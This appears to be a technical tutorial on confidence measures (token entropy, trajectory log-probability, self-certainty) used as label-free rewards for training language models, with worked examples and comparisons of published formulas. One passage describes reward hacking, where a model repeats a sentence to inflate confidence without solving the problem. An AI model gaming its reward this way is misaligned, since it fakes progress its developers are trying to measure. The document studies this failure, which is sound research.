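# Confidence measures for language model outputs used as intrinsic rewards

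## Next-token distributions, confidence and rewards without labels

A confidence measure scores a language model's output using only the model's own probabilities. A high score means that those probabilities were concentrated or that they favoured what the model wrote, but the output can still be false. The score can be used to choose among several answers sampled from the model. It can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where each output receives a number and training makes outputs with high numbers more likely. A reward that comes from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without an answer key or other outside check, is an *intrinsic reward*.

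Researchers have proposed many of these measures, and they are not interchangeable, though names like entropy, confidence and self-certainty make them sound so. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that different estimators of uncertainty measure different things and may not rank outputs the same way.

### From logits to probabilities

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in the vocabulary. The *softmax* function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each of the resulting values by their sum. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. A sampling program draws one token from this distribution, appends it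 to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Here, "response" means everything the model writes after the prompt, both the *reasoning trace* (the working) and the final answer.

This example shows the arithmetic with a vocabulary of four tokens, though real vocabularies are much larger. The prompt is "7 + 5 =" and the logits are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The last two columns give the results at other temperatures, a setting explained below.

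| Token | Logit | Probability | Natural log of probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 2 | 0.644 | −0.44 | 0.865 | 0.455 |
| "13" | 1 | 0.237 | −1.44 | 0.117 | 0.276 |
| "2" | 0 | 0.087 | −2.44 | 0.016 | 0.167 |
| "the" | −1 | 0.032 | −3.44 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

The *log-probability* is defined for a single token. If the sampled token is "12", its log-probability is −0.44; if it is "the", −3.44. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and taking logarithms conveniently turns this product into a sum. Extra tokens can lower this sum but never raise it, so many authors divide it by the number of tokens (*length normalization*).

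*Shannon entropy* belongs to the whole distribution. It is the average of the negative log-probabilities, with each token weighted by its own probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy of the table's distribution is 0.95. It would be 1.39, the maximum, if the four tokens were equally likely, and 0 if one token had all the probability. The entropy doesn't depend on which token is drawn, so drawing the unlikely token "the" gives a very low log-probability but leaves the entropy at 0.95.

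*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}$$

Let *U* be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the four tokens 0.25. Then KL(*U* ‖ *p*) is a quarter of (−0.95 + 0.05 + 1.05 + 2.05), or 0.55. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(*p* ‖ *U*) = 0.44, which is the maximum entropy of 1.39 minus the entropy of *p*, 0.95. Because the order changes the result, the phrase "distance from uniform" is ambiguous unless a paper specifies the order.

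*Temperature* is the number that the sampling program divides the logits by before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, without changing the order of the tokens. In the example, temperature 0.5 cuts the entropy from 0.95 to 0.46 and temperature 2 raises it to 1.25. A confidence figure therefore means little without the temperature used to compute it.

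### Selecting with a score and training on one

*Best-of-N selection* means sampling N responses to the same prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. If the score is average log-probability and four responses score −0.2, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.6, best-of-4 keeps the first. Selection doesn't change the model. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) used this method to compare confidence measures in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*. They drew 64 responses per question from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature 0.6, then used each measure to select one response from the first 4, 8, 16 or 32, or from all 64.

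Training uses the same scores to change the model. Most of the work on intrinsic rewards relies on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how good a result to expect on each question. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to one question, scores them all, and computes for each response *i* an *advantage*:

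$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Take the same four scores as rewards. Their mean is −0.4 and their standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update then makes the tokens of the first response more likely and those of the last less likely. (The full method also limits the size of each step and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.)

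Suppose the responses to another question score −2.2, −2.4, −2.4 and −2.6. Every response looks far less confident, but the advantages are identical because subtracting the mean removes whatever the responses have in common. Scores of −0.39, −0.40, −0.40 and −0.41 also give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales trivial differences up to the size of larger ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a corresponding bias with ordinary correctness rewards, where questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong produce larger advantages. The effect can arise on more questions with a confidence score, since two responses almost never receive exactly the same value.

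### Why anyone wants rewards without labels

The standard method for training models to reason about mathematics requires problems with known answers. A program extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known one; for code, it runs tests. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to look for an alternative. Labeling takes a lot of human effort, and further progress requires harder problems, which take even more effort to label. Also, once models match or surpass experts in a field, people may be unable to supply reliable answers.

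The training run in *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 sampled responses each, so one pass produces some nine million responses, too many for people to grade. An answer key solves the problem for arithmetic, but Yang and colleagues note that each new question needs its own key, and that creative writing or a long interaction with software may have many acceptable outcomes and no key. Learned *reward models*, separate networks that grade responses, can grade some of these responses, but they are expensive to train and become unreliable on text unlike their training data. Kang and colleagues therefore looked for a score that the language model already produces as a by-product of writing.

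The second reason is mostly a hope so far. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) raises the prospect of systems that keep improving as they pass the limits of human oversight. It trained models on self-certainty alone and claims to match answer-key GRPO on mathematical reasoning. But its evidence comes from tasks with known answers, because without them it would be hard to tell whether the reward had worked. This leaves open whether confidence would still track correctness on problems that no person can check, which is difficult to test.

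### Three things one can ask of confidence

All these rewards assume that confidence goes with correctness. Yang and colleagues split this assumption into two parts for entropy rewards. The model must already give a useful share of probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. This leaves the meaning of "correlate" open, and people who argue about whether models "know what they know" are often arguing about different properties.

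- *Ranking responses to one question.* Among several responses to the same prompt, the correct ones get higher scores than the incorrect ones.
- *Ranking questions by difficulty.* Scores are higher on questions that the model usually gets right than on questions it usually gets wrong.
- *Calibration.* The score works as a probability: of all the responses that score 0.8, about 80% are correct.

A score can be calibrated and rank questions correctly without distinguishing between responses to the same question, which training requires. For example, if a model answers question A correctly 80% of the time and question B 20% of the time, a score that gives 0.8 to every response to A and 0.2 to every response to B is perfectly calibrated and ranks the two questions correctly. But it is useless for best-of-N, because all the candidates tie, and it provides no learning signal in GRPO, because every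 reward equals the group mean.

The reverse case is just as easy to build. Take a score that always puts correct responses above incorrect ones on the same question, then add a random constant for each question. Calibration is gone, and so is any information about difficulty, but best-of-N picks exactly the same responses as before and the GRPO advantages do not move. Selection and GRPO need only the ranking of responses to one question. (GRPO also uses the relative spacing of the scores, so it asks for slightly more than an order.)

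Kang and colleagues plot the self-certainty of correct and incorrect responses to difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and the correct responses have the higher average. But the plot pools responses from many questions. Easier questions contribute more correct responses and probably more confident ones, so the gap could appear even if self-certainty could not separate right from wrong on any single question. Best-of-N accuracy is the cleaner test because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

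Most of these measures are not designed to be calibrated. An average log-probability of −0.4, for example, does not mean that an output will be correct any particular fraction of the time. Yang and colleagues state that neither sequence likelihood nor entropy is a probability of correctness without further calibration.

### From classifiers to language models

The idea of learning from a model's own confidence dates back at least to *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004), which trains a classifier on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. The method adds a penalty to the usual training objective, equal to the entropy of the classifier's predictions on the unlabeled examples times a weight λ. The penalty pushes the classifier toward confident predictions, which moves the boundary between classes into regions with few examples. This helps if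 the classes form separate clusters.

The penalty helped modestly. Averaged over 75 artificial two-class set-ups, it reduced the error from 14.9% for the same classifier without the unlabeled data to 14.1%. Labels for every example would have reduced it to 10.4%. In a more telling experiment, the true boundary ran through the middle of each clump, so the unlabeled data carried no information about the classes. The penalty did no harm there because cross-validation on the labeled examples set its weight, λ, close to zero. A model that trains on an intrinsic reward alone has no labels with which to make this adjustment when the reward's assumption fails.

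*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts a trained image classifier to new images without labels, by adjusting it to lower the entropy of its predictions. For a single image, this has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most likely. Tent avoids that by adjusting parameters shared by a whole batch of images, and it changes less than 1% of the network. On ImageNet-C, a test set of artificially corrupted photographs, the error fell to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% when only the network's normalization statistics were re-estimated on the new images, a comparison that isolates the effect of the entropy step fairly well.

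In the same paper, adaptation raised the error rate of a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on photographs of house numbers. Confidence probably had little to do with correctness on those images, so increasing it mostly reinforced mistakes. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes related problems in later work: adapting on high-entropy samples can hurt performance, and errors can accumulate as adaptation continues.

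In 2025 several groups carried the idea over to language models. The move is less direct than it looks. A classifier produces one distribution over a handful of classes, and being sure of the class is the same thing as being sure of the answer. A language model produces a separate distribution at every token, and most tokens are not the answer, so somebody has to decide which positions count and how to combine them. He and colleagues sort the resulting rewards into two families: certainty-based rewards, which use the probabilities along a single response, and ensemble-based rewards, which use agreement among several responses to the same question. (In older reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" reward usually meant a bonus for novelty or curiosity. That pulls nearly the opposite way, toward unfamiliar outputs, where a confidence reward concentrates probability on familiar ones.)

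*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. For example, if a model keeps repeating one sentence, the next token soon becomes very predictable, and average confidence rises even though the model is doing no mathematics. Best-of-N is affected only when such a response is among the samples, but training on a confidence reward makes these responses more common with each update.

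Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* claims that computing self-certainty with the current version of the model, instead of a frozen copy, guards against exploitation. He et al. found that every intrinsic method they trained produced early gains and then collapsed. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026) still treats it as an open question whether optimizing mean self-certainty leads to lasting improvement.

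The following table lists the confidence measures, where *p* is the next-token distribution and *U* is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | Shannon entropy of *p*, usually averaged over positions; the reward is its negative |
| Trajectory log-probability | Log-probability of the sampled response, summed or averaged over tokens; papers often call this reward "trajectory-level entropy" |
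| Response probability | Product of the probabilities of all sampled tokens, with no length normalization |
| Answer probability | Probability of the final answer, either given one reasoning trace or summed over all traces |
| Self-certainty | KL(*U* ‖ *p*), averaged over positions |
| Probability disparity | Gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens, averaged over positions |
| Semantic entropy | Entropy of the distribution over groups of sampled answers that mean the same thing |
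| Majority-vote reward | 1 for a response whose answer is the most frequent in its sampled group, otherwise 0 |

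## Token entropy and the log-probability of a response

Many confidence rewards start from either the entropy of the next-token distribution or the log-probability of the sampled token, computed at each position. Some papers sum these values over the response and others average them, sometimes under the same name, and the choice can change which response scores highest.

### Scoring a whole response

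Let a response *y* have *T* tokens, and let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the next-token distribution at position *t*, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The *token entropy* at position *t* is *H*(*p<sub>t</sub>*), the entropy of that distribution. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of its token entropies, or that sum divided by *T*.

The *trajectory log-probability* depends only on the tokens that the model wrote. ("Trajectory" is the reinforcement-learning term for a complete sequence of actions, which here means the response.)

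$$\log p(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(y_t)$$

It too can be a sum or, after division by *T*, an average. *Response probability* is *p*(*y*) itself, the product of the token probabilities. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the negative of the average log-probability:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\log p(y)\right)$$

Suppose the model wrote three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The response probability is 0.36, the summed log-probability is −1.02, the average per token is −0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. A model choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. The token entropy can't be calculated from these figures, because it also depends on the probabilities of the tokens that the model didn't write.

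Response probability and summed log-probability rank responses in the same order because the logarithm is an increasing function. For the same reason, the response with the lowest perplexity has the highest average log-probability. Best-of-N selection therefore picks the same response with either measure in a pair, but GRPO's updates differ because they also depend on the spacing of the scores. If four responses have log-probabilities of −30, −35, −35 and −40, using these as rewards gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the rewards are the probabilities instead, the most likely response scores about 150 times as high as the next two, and the advantages become +1.73, −0.57, −0.57 and −0.59. The update then favours one response and penalises the other three almost equally.

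### Why the two sums agree on average

Summed token entropy and summed negative log-probability have the same expected value. That value is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

This sum runs over every response the model could write to the prompt. There are too many to list, so researchers estimate *H*(*Y*) from samples.

The proof starts with one position and a fixed beginning of the response. The sampler draws token *j* with probability *p<sub>t,j</sub>*, and the negative log-probability is then −log *p<sub>t,j</sub>*. Averaging over the possible draws gives −Σ *p<sub>t,j</sub>* log *p<sub>t,j</sub>*, which is the definition of *H*(*p<sub>t</sub>*). Next, average both quantities over all the beginnings that the model might have written, and add up the positions:

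$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t H(p_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t -\log p_t(y_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y)] = H(Y)$$

This is the *chain rule* of entropy. It holds even when responses differ in length, because one can pad the shorter ones with a dummy token of probability 1, which adds zero to both sums. The sampler and the score must use the same distribution. If the sampler runs at temperature 0.6 and the score uses probabilities at temperature 1, the equality generally fails.

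Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, build a reward from each side of the identity. They sample N responses and average either the negative log-probabilities or the summed token entropies. They note that reinforcement learning commonly uses the token-level version because it has low variance.

The variance in log-probability comes from sampling. Suppose that at a single position, one token has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1. The entropy is 0.325, whichever token the sampler draws. The negative log-probability is 0.105 nine times out of ten and 2.303 otherwise. Its mean is also 0.325, but its standard deviation is 0.66, about twice the mean. Estimating the entropy from log-probabilities to within 10% (one standard error) would take about 400 draws, while computing it from the distribution gives the exact value.

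Statisticians call this replacement of a random value by its conditional average *Rao-Blackwellization*. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses it to estimate the entropy of the next stretch of text, and reports very low variance with two to four sampled continuations. The remaining noise comes from which prefixes were sampled. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies the same step to the divergence between two models, and proves that the resulting estimator is unbiased and has lower or equal variance.

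For the entropy of a whole response, the guarantee holds for each position alone but not always for the sum. Suppose a model has three possible responses, each with probability 1/3. It writes "a" and stops with probability 1/3, or it writes "b" and then "c" or "d" with equal probability. Every response has a negative log-probability of 1.099, which equals the entropy, so one sample is enough. Summed token entropy is 0.637 for "a" and 1.330 for the other two, so it has the correct mean but varies between responses. This matters more for a reward than for an estimate, because token entropy ranks "a" above two equally likely responses only because no further choice follows "a".

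### Sums, averages and the name "trajectory-level entropy"

The log-probability of one sampled response, the reward that papers call "trajectory-level entropy", gives very little information about the entropy of the whole distribution. A response with probability 0.36 has a log-probability of −1.02, however the remaining 0.64 is distributed. The entropy is 0.65 if a single alternative has all of the remainder, but 5.07 if a thousand alternatives share it equally. Estimating the entropy requires averaging the negative log-probability over many samples.

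He and colleagues call their reward "total" trajectory-level entropy in the text and identify it with the log-probability of the sequence, but the formula in their table of rewards divides by length, so the word "total" does not reliably indicate a sum. They also describe trajectory-level entropy as the logarithm of response probability. That is true of the summed token log-probabilities, but their average is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and this mean is the reciprocal of the perplexity. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also use the averaged form in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, and they say so explicitly.

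Both groups credit the reward to Agarwal and colleagues, whose method is called EM-RL, but they average over tokens where Agarwal and colleagues sum. The EM-RL "sequence" reward is log *p*(*y*), and the "token" reward is the negative of the summed token entropy. Neither is divided by length. An extra token can raise an average but can't raise either of these sums, so what He and colleagues and Jin and colleagues report about trajectory-level entropy in training may not carry over to EM-RL.

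RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), averages token entropy over the response instead of summing it, although the paper calls the result the "total entropy". So RENT and the token version of EM-RL are the same reward only when all responses have the same length.

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, use response probability, in a method called RLSC. Their objective is the expected probability of a sampled response:

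$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[p(y)] = \sum_y p(y)^2$$

The sum of the squared response probabilities is the chance that two independent samples are identical. For two possible responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Li and colleagues present this objective as the principle behind majority voting. The analogy is loose because voting compares final answers, while this objective compares whole responses. Two long derivations that both end in "12" will almost never match word for word.

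Response probability is also very small for responses of ordinary length. Even a very confident response of 300 tokens, with an average log-probability of −0.1 per token, has a probability of about 10<sup>−13</sup>. Li and colleagues sum the log-probabilities without normalizing for length, and use the resulting probability to weight each response in the loss. They also recommend adding a constant, such as 0.1, to the weight to stabilize training. Because 10<sup>−13</sup> is negligible compared with 0.1, responses of ordinary length all get practically the same weight. If their reported runs used a constant of that size, response probability probably contributed little to the gain.

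| Reward | Source | Score for one response | Combined over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-RL, sequence | Agarwal and colleagues | Log-probability | Sum |
| EM-RL, token | Agarwal and colleagues | Negative token entropy | Sum |
| "Trajectory-level entropy" | He and colleagues; Jin and colleagues | Log-probability | Average |
| RENT | Prabhudesai and colleagues | Negative token entropy | Average |
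| RLSC | Li and colleagues | Response probability | Product |

### How division by length breaks the equality

The chain rule does not cover averages over responses of varying length. Suppose that a model either answers a question directly in two tokens, with probability 0.9, or starts with "Wait" and writes ten tokens, with probability 0.1, and that it is certain of every token after the first.

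| | Probability | Tokens | Summed token entropy | Summed negative log-probability | Average token entropy | Average negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.9 | 2 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.163 | 0.053 |
| "Wait" | 0.1 | 10 | 0.325 | 2.303 | 0.033 | 0.230 |
| Expected value | | 2.8 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.150 | 0.070 |

The expected sums agree, but the expected averages differ by a factor of two. The proof relied on the rare large value of 2.303 balancing the common small value of 0.105. Dividing by length reduces the large value to a tenth but the small one only to a half, so they no longer balance. In general, the expected averages can differ whenever the sampled token affects the response's length, as it nearly always does in reasoning, where a word like "Wait" tends to start a new stretch of work.

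Dividing by a fixed number, such as the maximum length, would preserve the equality. Dividing the total for a large batch by the number of tokens in the batch would also preserve it, giving 0.325 / 2.8 = 0.116 for both scores. The published averages instead divide each response's total by its own length.

The confidence ranking also depends on which column the researcher uses. Lower values mean more confidence, so the "Wait" response ranks first on average token entropy and the direct answer ranks first on average log-probability. The two tie on summed token entropy.

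### When the rare token is the right one

Suppose the model has just written "7 + 5 = 13". The next token is "So" with probability 0.9, which carries the error forward, or "Wait" with probability 0.1, which begins a correction. Token entropy at this position is 0.325 whichever token is sampled, but the log-probability is −0.105 for "So" and −2.303 for "Wait".

In a group of ten responses, nine would typically continue with "So" and one, the corrected response, with "Wait". If the responses were otherwise equal, GRPO with the log-probability reward would give each of the nine an advantage of +0.33 and the corrected response an advantage of −3. With the token-entropy reward, all ten would receive the same reward and an advantage of zero.

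Log-probability has what Jin and colleagues call *token dependence*, while token entropy does not. The drawn token still affects token entropy indirectly by changing the distributions at later positions. Token entropy can therefore reward the correction if it leads to a derivation that is easy for the model, but the score falls if it leads to a hard case analysis.

Log-probability carries information that token entropy discards, so token entropy is not necessarily the better reward. Most rare tokens are probably not corrections, and some are sampling errors, such as "the" after "7 + 5 =". Log-probability penalizes such an error immediately, while token entropy reflects it only if it makes the following text less predictable. Whether this extra information helps depends on how often the model's less likely choices are mistakes. When the model's most likely continuation is wrong, log-probability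 penalizes responses that depart from it, including correct ones.

The example also conflicts with a proposition in the appendix of He and colleagues' paper. They sketch a proof that the more probable of two responses always receives the higher reward, for a family of rewards that they say includes token entropy. With "So" and "Wait", one continuation is nine times as probable as the other, but the token entropies are equal. The proof sketch covers response probability and majority voting, but not token entropy. Training on token entropy may still concentrate probability on a few responses, but the mechanism would have to differ from the one in the proposition.

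Agarwal and colleagues suggest using the log-probability version of the EM-RL reward for shorter mathematics tasks, where a few different solutions are plausible, and the token-entropy version for long chains of reasoning, where certainty at every step may keep the reasoning on track. Their benchmark averages don't show whether this reasonable guess is right, since the token-entropy version scored slightly higher on both mathematics and code.

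### Entropy at branching words

Entropy is spread very unevenly over the tokens of a response. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, at temperature 1, and computed the entropy at more than a million token positions. It was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 at only 20%.

Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose", "since" and "thus", which open or redirect a step of reasoning. The lowest-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions, which the preceding text largely determines. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens* because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning.

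Average token entropy mostly reflects the high-entropy positions. By these figures, the top fifth of positions adds at least 0.134 to the average (0.2 × 0.672), and the bottom half adds at most 0.005. A reward for low average entropy therefore has little effect on the routine half of the text. A model can increase the reward by becoming more certain at forks, by writing fewer of them, or by adding predictable text, which lowers the average.

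One way Wang and colleagues tested whether low average entropy is desirable was to set separate temperatures for forks and other positions. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at forks than elsewhere. Raising it gave much better results at forks than elsewhere, where it could produce nonsense. They also trained models with an answer key, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy for updates. On a 32-billion-parameter model, this beat training on all tokens by 11.04 points on the 2025 AIME and 7.71 on the 2024 AIME. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the two methods performed comparably. Training on only the other 80% of tokens markedly reduced performance.

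This makes forks important, but it doesn't show that uncertainty at a fork is good in itself. Lowering the temperature makes the model take the most probable branch more often, whether or not that branch is right. Training on correctness could also lower the entropy at the same fork by moving probability to the right branch, which would be an improvement. An entropy reward rewards both changes equally. It also rewards the model for becoming more certain about "thus" over "so", where the choice may affect only the wording.

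A different experiment suggests that lowering entropy can improve accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the logits at each step, without training the model, to reduce the entropy to a floor between 0.1 and 0.5. This changed only the positions with entropy above the floor, including any that Wang and colleagues would count as forks. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, from 40.5% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.6% to 21.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

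*Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token, did worse, scoring 45.1%, 40.8% and 19.6%. The differences are small, and some of the benchmarks contain few problems, but the pattern is consistent with accuracy peaking somewhere between free sampling and greedy decoding. The two groups also used different models, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs in a mode that writes long reasoning traces, where there may be more to gain from trying another branch. An entropy reward is highest at zero entropy, so it favors lower entropy even past such a peak.

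Prabhudesai and colleagues found that a response's accuracy correlates much more strongly with the model's confidence in the last part of the response than in the first. High entropy early in a solution may only mean that the model hasn't worked anything out yet. RENT nevertheless gives every position the same weight, so it rewards certainty at the start of a response as much as certainty at the end.

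## Self-certainty as divergence from the uniform distribution

Token entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's probability, so very unlikely tokens barely affect it. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so most of the score comes from tokens that the model will almost certainly never write. Kang and colleagues introduced self-certainty on the hypothesis that a confident distribution is far from uniform, and they kept it because it selected better answers than the other measures they tried.

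### The formula and its sign

Let *V* be the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The uniform distribution gives each of them 1/*V*, so the definition of KL divergence becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \frac{1}{V} \log \frac{1/V}{p_j} = -\log V - \frac{1}{V} \sum_{j=1}^{V} \log p_j$$

The logarithm of the ratio splits into −log *V* and −log *p<sub>j</sub>*. The first term is the same for every token, so averaging over the vocabulary leaves it unchanged. The score for a response is the mean of the divergence over its positions.

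Self-certainty is the logarithm of the ratio of the token probabilities' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is always 1/*V*, because the probabilities sum to 1. The geometric mean is *e* raised to the average log-probability. Self-certainty is zero for the uniform distribution, where the two means are equal, and positive for every other distribution.

Kang and colleagues score two responses to a question about the price of sixteen glasses, which cost $5 each except that every second glass costs 60% of that. One response correctly answers $64 and has a self-certainty of 17.81. The other treats the prices as an endlessly shrinking series, answers $12.50 and has a self-certainty of 17.13. The gap of 0.68 means that a typical vocabulary item was about half as likely at a typical position in the correct response as in the incorrect one. Some of the gap may come from a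 difference in style, since the correct response ignored the formatting instruction and worked through the problem in free text first.

Programs usually compute the score from the logits. If *z<sub>j</sub>* is the logit of token *j*, the softmax gives log *p<sub>j</sub>* = *z<sub>j</sub>* − logsumexp(*z*), where logsumexp(*z*) is the logarithm of the sum of all the *e<sup>z</sup>* terms. Substituting this into the formula gives

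$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{logsumexp}(z) - \mathrm{mean}(z) - \log V$$

For the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the "7 + 5 =" example, this is 2.44 − 0.50 − 1.39 = 0.55, the same value as before. The logit form also avoids the infinite values that can arise when very small probabilities round to zero before their logarithms are taken.

Sampling filters cause the same problem. Kang and colleagues sampled with a *top-p* setting of 0.9, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90% and sets the probability of the rest to zero. Self-certainty would be infinite whenever the filter removed a token, so it has to be computed from the unfiltered distribution.

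Published formulas differ in the sign of log *V*. Kang and colleagues and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* print the correct version. The derivation in He and colleagues' appendix is also correct, but a table there adds log *V* to the average of −log *p<sub>j</sub>* instead of subtracting it. The mistake raises every score by 2 log *V*, or about 24 for a vocabulary of 150,000. It is harmless in practice, because adding a constant doesn't change a ranking and GRPO subtracts the group mean.

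Jin and colleagues write KL(*U* ‖ *p*) as log *V* plus the average log-probability, and say that it increases as the distribution concentrates. This expression is the negative of the correct one, so it never rises above zero and falls as the distribution concentrates. A model trained to maximize it would drift toward random text. The self-certainty values they report are positive, so their experiments presumably used the right sign.

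Kang and colleagues point out that one can also drop the −log *V* term and use only the average of −log *p<sub>j</sub>*. This variant ranks responses identically, but its scores are about 12 higher with a typical vocabulary. Self-certainty scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking which form each paper's code computes.

### Reversing the arguments

Swapping the two distributions gives

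$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, U) = \sum_j p_j \log (V p_j) = \log V - H(p)$$

KL(*p* ‖ *U*) is negative entropy plus a constant, so rewarding it is the same as rewarding low token entropy. Its maximum is log *V*, reached when one token has all the probability. He et al. write that minimizing entropy is "functionally similar" to maximizing the divergence from uniform. The two are identical for KL(*p* ‖ *U*), but the statement can fail badly for self-certainty, as the next example shows.

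He et al. also express several of the rewards in terms of a weighted average of −log *p<sub>j</sub>*, the surprisal of token *j*. Trajectory log-probability puts all the weight on the sampled token, token entropy weights each token by its probability, and both rewards rise as the average falls. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally and rises with the average, so it is high when a randomly chosen vocabulary item would typically have a very low probability.

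Take two distributions over four tokens:

| | Probabilities | Token entropy | KL(*p* ‖ *U*) | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.22 | 2.08 |
| B | 0.6, about 0.4, 0.000001, 0.000001 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 5.88 |

In A, the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, while in B it splits the probability almost evenly between two. A has lower entropy, but B has almost three times the self-certainty.

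The reason is that the logarithm of one in a million is −13.8, so the two tokens in B with that probability supply 95% of its average surprise. Raising the first token from 0.6 to 0.97 and lowering the second from 0.4 to 0.03 would make the choice between them nearly certain, but would add only 0.53 to B's self-certainty. Lowering the two excluded tokens from one in a million to one in a hundred million would add 2.30, although no reader of the output could notice the change.

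### The same effect with a real vocabulary

The four-token example understates the effect because half of its tokens still have substantial probability in B. The Llama 3.1 models that Kang and colleagues used have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Suppose the first token has probability 0.50, the second 0.49, and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over all the others. The model can then increase the first token's probability to 0.98 by raising that token's logit or by lowering the second token's logit.

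| | First token | Second token | All others together | Token entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 4.61 |
| After raising the first logit | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 7.82 |
| After lowering the second logit | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.33 | 3.93 |

Both changes make the model's distribution far more concentrated and lower its entropy. Self-certainty rises with one change but falls when the second token's logit drops. The softmax redistributes the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. Most of it goes to the first token, but the share of the other 128,254 tokens, which determine the score, also nearly doubles.

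When the vocabulary is large and the probability outside the two leading candidates is spread evenly over the other tokens, self-certainty is close to log(1/r), where r is the total probability of those other tokens. In the first row, r is 0.01, so self-certainty is about log(1/0.01) = 4.61. The split between the two leading candidates has almost no effect. In a real model, the remaining probability is far from evenly spread, which raises the score further, but the leading candidates still contribute only a few of the 128,256 terms.

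This also explains why self-certainty and entropy often move together. When the context strongly determines the next word, the leading logit probably stands well above all the others, as in the second row. The leading probability then rises, the remainder falls, and both measures indicate more confidence. They differ mainly when a few candidates share most of the probability and none is clearly ahead.

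### No upper limit

Negative entropy can't rise above zero, so an entropy reward can't increase further once a model is certain at every position. Self-certainty has no upper limit, because it grows as any token's probability approaches zero. The table shows a four-token distribution whose last three tokens all have the same small probability.

| Probability of each unlikely token | Token entropy | Self-certainty |
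|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.003 | 5.52 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00004 | 8.98 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0000006 | 12.43 |

Self-certainty increases by 3.45 with each successive row, while entropy barely changes after the second. Numerical precision and the size of the logits that the network can produce eventually limit self-certainty, although the formula itself has no upper bound.

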